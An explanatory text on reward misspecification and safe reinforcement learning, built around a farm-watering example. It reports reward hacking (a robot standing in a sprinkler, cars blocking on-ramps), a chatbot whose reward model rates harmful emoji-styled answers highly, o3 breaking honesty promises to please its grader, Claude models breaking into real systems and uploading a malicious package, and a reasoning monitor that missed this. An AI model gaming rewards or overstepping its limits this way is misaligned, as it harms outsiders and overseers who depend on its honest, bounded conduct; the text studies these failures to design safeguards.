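In one of their tests, a robot waters tomatoes. Its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Training on the proxy lowered the true reward from the base policy's 5.86 to 2.35. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. Self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could move faster, and the true score, based on total commuting time, became about 25 times worse.

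### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Developers often train a reward model on people's ratings instead of writing the reward by hand. Like a learned environment model, it can have a low average error and still be badly wrong about rare actions. If it predicts a reward of 0.95 per step for night watering when the true reward is 0.05, a policy that always waters at night has a predicted score of 9.5 and a true score of 0.5.

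*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* uses the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a reward model has low average error on its training data, but the policy that maximises it has high regret under the true reward. The paper's example is a chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer can be written in many styles, and some, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji, will hardly ever appear in the training data. The reward model can rate harmful answers in that style highly with almost no increase in its average error, and the chatbot may then learn to give them.

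If the data give every action in every state some probability, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. But the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest action. If night watering made up only one in a million rated steps, the same mistake would add less than one millionth to the average error. Better data collection doesn't always help. If 1,000 bad policies never take the same action in the same state, the actions of at least one of them make up no more than a thousandth of the data. The paper proves that, with enough such policies, every data distribution is unsafe.

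These are worst-case results. They show that a harmful reward model can fit the data, but not how likely training is to produce one. Lukas, one of the paper's authors, expects deep learning to do better than the worst case.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

A common safeguard is to penalise the agent for departing from a trusted policy. The penalty usually depends on the KL divergence, which measures how strongly, on average, the agent's actions are evidence that the agent chose them rather than the trusted policy. If the agent always takes an action that the trusted policy takes 1% of the time, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the trusted policy never takes that action, the divergence is infinite. A limit on divergence from the agronomist's own behaviour would therefore rule out anything she never does.

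Developers usually have only an imitation of the trusted policy, which can make the limit much weaker, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. An imitator trained without examples of the agronomist near the old valve has no data showing that she would leave it closed, so it may give some probability to her opening it. If that probability is 1%, the agent can open the valve using 4.6 nats of the limit.

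Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of the agronomist's behaviour and favours simple ones. As in the safety theorem for the pessimistic agent, each ordinary explanation has a copy that fits the data equally well until some event E first happens, but predicts that she will then do whatever maximises the agent's reward. If the copy takes 20 more bits to describe, its weight is at least 1/2²⁰ of the original's. After E, the agent can therefore switch to maximising reward with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 13.9 nats, however long it continues. More data on the agronomist help only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, which takes extremely long.

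Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument on the language model Mixtral. The agent played a teacher and received reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. It could diverge from the original model by at most 10 or 20 nats over a whole conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to send empty messages, because the student then sent empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations better 89% of the time. With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time, but GPT-3.5 still rated the original model's conversations better in 85% of comparisons.

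A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher this silent, so the agent probably diverged more from human behaviour than from the model imitating it. The result was bad but not catastrophic. The experiment didn't test whether an unprecedented event triggers the switch.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also find that if very large errors in the reward are common enough, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they examined did not appear to have such errors.

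An agent whose actions stay close to the base policy's may also end up in unfamiliar situations. In Laidlaw and colleagues' diabetes simulation, giving slightly less insulin each time took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on differences in actions did no better than the base policy, while a penalty that also covered the states the agent visited reduced the true loss by about a third. Both results use the penalty strength that worked best, and a developer who can't measure the true reward would find it hard to choose that strength.

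Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted person assigns. If one such model assigns zero probability to the agronomist opening the valve, the agent can't open it. When the models disagree, the remaining probability goes to asking for help. With probability at least 1−δ, the imitator restricts the agent at least as strongly as the real person's policy would. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for large models.

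### Evidence from recent language models

A model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A good record under the grader is therefore not enough to distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy of a model on documents claiming that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on documents claiming the reverse.

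They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one coding test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so training had apparently made the model more responsive to its grader. The results don't show how the released o3 behaves, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

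Serious harm can also come from pursuing an assigned task too narrowly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of information and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

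Anthropic concluded that the models had misread evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their task. It found no sign of goals beyond the task. A floor on the number of tests solved would not have protected the outsiders, because the damage to them didn't affect that number. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as severe. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

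### Setting the floor on audited outcomes

The farmer can set the floor on outcomes that someone checks independently, such as the weight of the harvest or soil samples from random parts of the field. This would expose an agent that waters only the sensor. But audits cost money, so the farmer will have less data. With 100 audited episodes, the sample average must be about 6.6 to establish with 95% confidence, using Hoeffding's inequality, that the true average is at least 5.4. If the audits cover only the new policy's episodes, the farm also has to run that policy before anyone knows whether it is safe.

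An automated audit may have the same weakness as the training reward. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares the scores that verifiers give a model's explanations with an exact measure of the true reward. When a verifier supplied the training reward, its scores were near-perfect while the true reward fell behind. The paper advises against trusting a verifier blindly. Before training, it tests each verifier on texts of known quality and records whether the scores are too high or too low. For a floor, scoring too low is the safer error, because if an audit never overrates a policy, any policy that passes it is above F.

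The audit must also stay independent of the agent. If the agent trains on the results or can tell when an audit is coming, it may learn to please the auditor, as o3 did with its grader. The agent's own explanations are also weak evidence. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated.

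### Planning for the worst plausible reward

If nobody can write down the true reward, the agent can consider every reward function that fits what it knows and choose the policy with the best worst case. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2018) does this using demonstrations from an expert. It keeps every reward function under which the expert's policy scores within ε of the best possible score.

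In one example, the expert takes a route worth 100 under one reward function and 70 under another. A second route is worth 90 under both. If both reward functions fit the demonstration, the agent takes the second route, because its worst case is 90, compared with 70 for the expert's route. In a simulated grid, the expert had crossed only four of the five types of terrain, and the agent avoided the fifth. In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the agent moved past one unfamiliar object after a second expert's demonstrations showed that it was harmless.

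Huang and colleagues allow explicit constraints on the reward, such as a minimum score for a known policy, so the agronomist's estimate can rule out reward functions as well as environment models. This works only if "at least 6" describes the controller's true performance.

The method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If none of the features distinguishes a wet field from a wet sensor, no reward function in the set can penalise the trick. The expert must also be nearly optimal. The present controller averages 6 and the best policy averages 8, so ε would have to be at least 2. A larger ε leaves more reward functions in the set and makes the agent more cautious. The set also needs limits. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without them every policy can have an infinitely bad worst case,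 so the agent has no basis for choosing between policies.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the demonstrations with a known correlation r between the training reward and the true reward under a reference policy. If a new policy raises the training reward by g standard deviations, its true reward changes by at least

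r · g − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − g²)

standard deviations. Here χ² measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions differs from the reference policy's.

Suppose the controller is the reference policy and its true average is 6, r is 0.9, g is 1, and one standard deviation is 1 point per episode. If χ² is 2, the new policy's true average is at least 6.46. If χ² is 26, the bound falls to 4.72, which is below the floor even though the training score has risen just as much. The bound holds only if the new policy stays within states and actions that the controller sometimes reaches, because the correlation doesn't cover any others. It also depends on the correct r, which the farmer can estimate only by auditing the true outcomes of some of the controller's actions.

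### Several floors for several outcomes

The farmer can set separate floors for yield, water left in the reservoir and soil health, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* guarantees with high probability that a new policy is almost as good as the baseline on every listed reward. The largest permitted loss on each is ε · V_max / (1−γ), where ε limits how far the policy may depart from the baseline, especially for actions with little data. With V_max = 10 and γ = 0.9, limiting the loss to 0.6 points requires ε = 0.006, so the policy can change very little.

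Each floor still depends on how someone measures the outcome. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies Seldonian constraints to language models. It builds on a method that uses a learned cost model to measure harmfulness. If the cost model underrates the harm in a rare kind of answer, a language model can pass the test and still give that answer.

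Floors don't protect outcomes that nobody lists. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) studies an agent that divides limited resources among several things people value but is rewarded for only some of them. If the optimisation settles on a final state, everything the reward leaves out ends up at its minimum. On the farm, the agent might meet all three floors by taking water from a stream that the neighbours need. A fourth floor could protect the stream, but only if someone thinks of it in advance. Laidlaw and colleagues similarly object that constraints in general replace the problem of designing a reward with the problem of choosing the right constraints.
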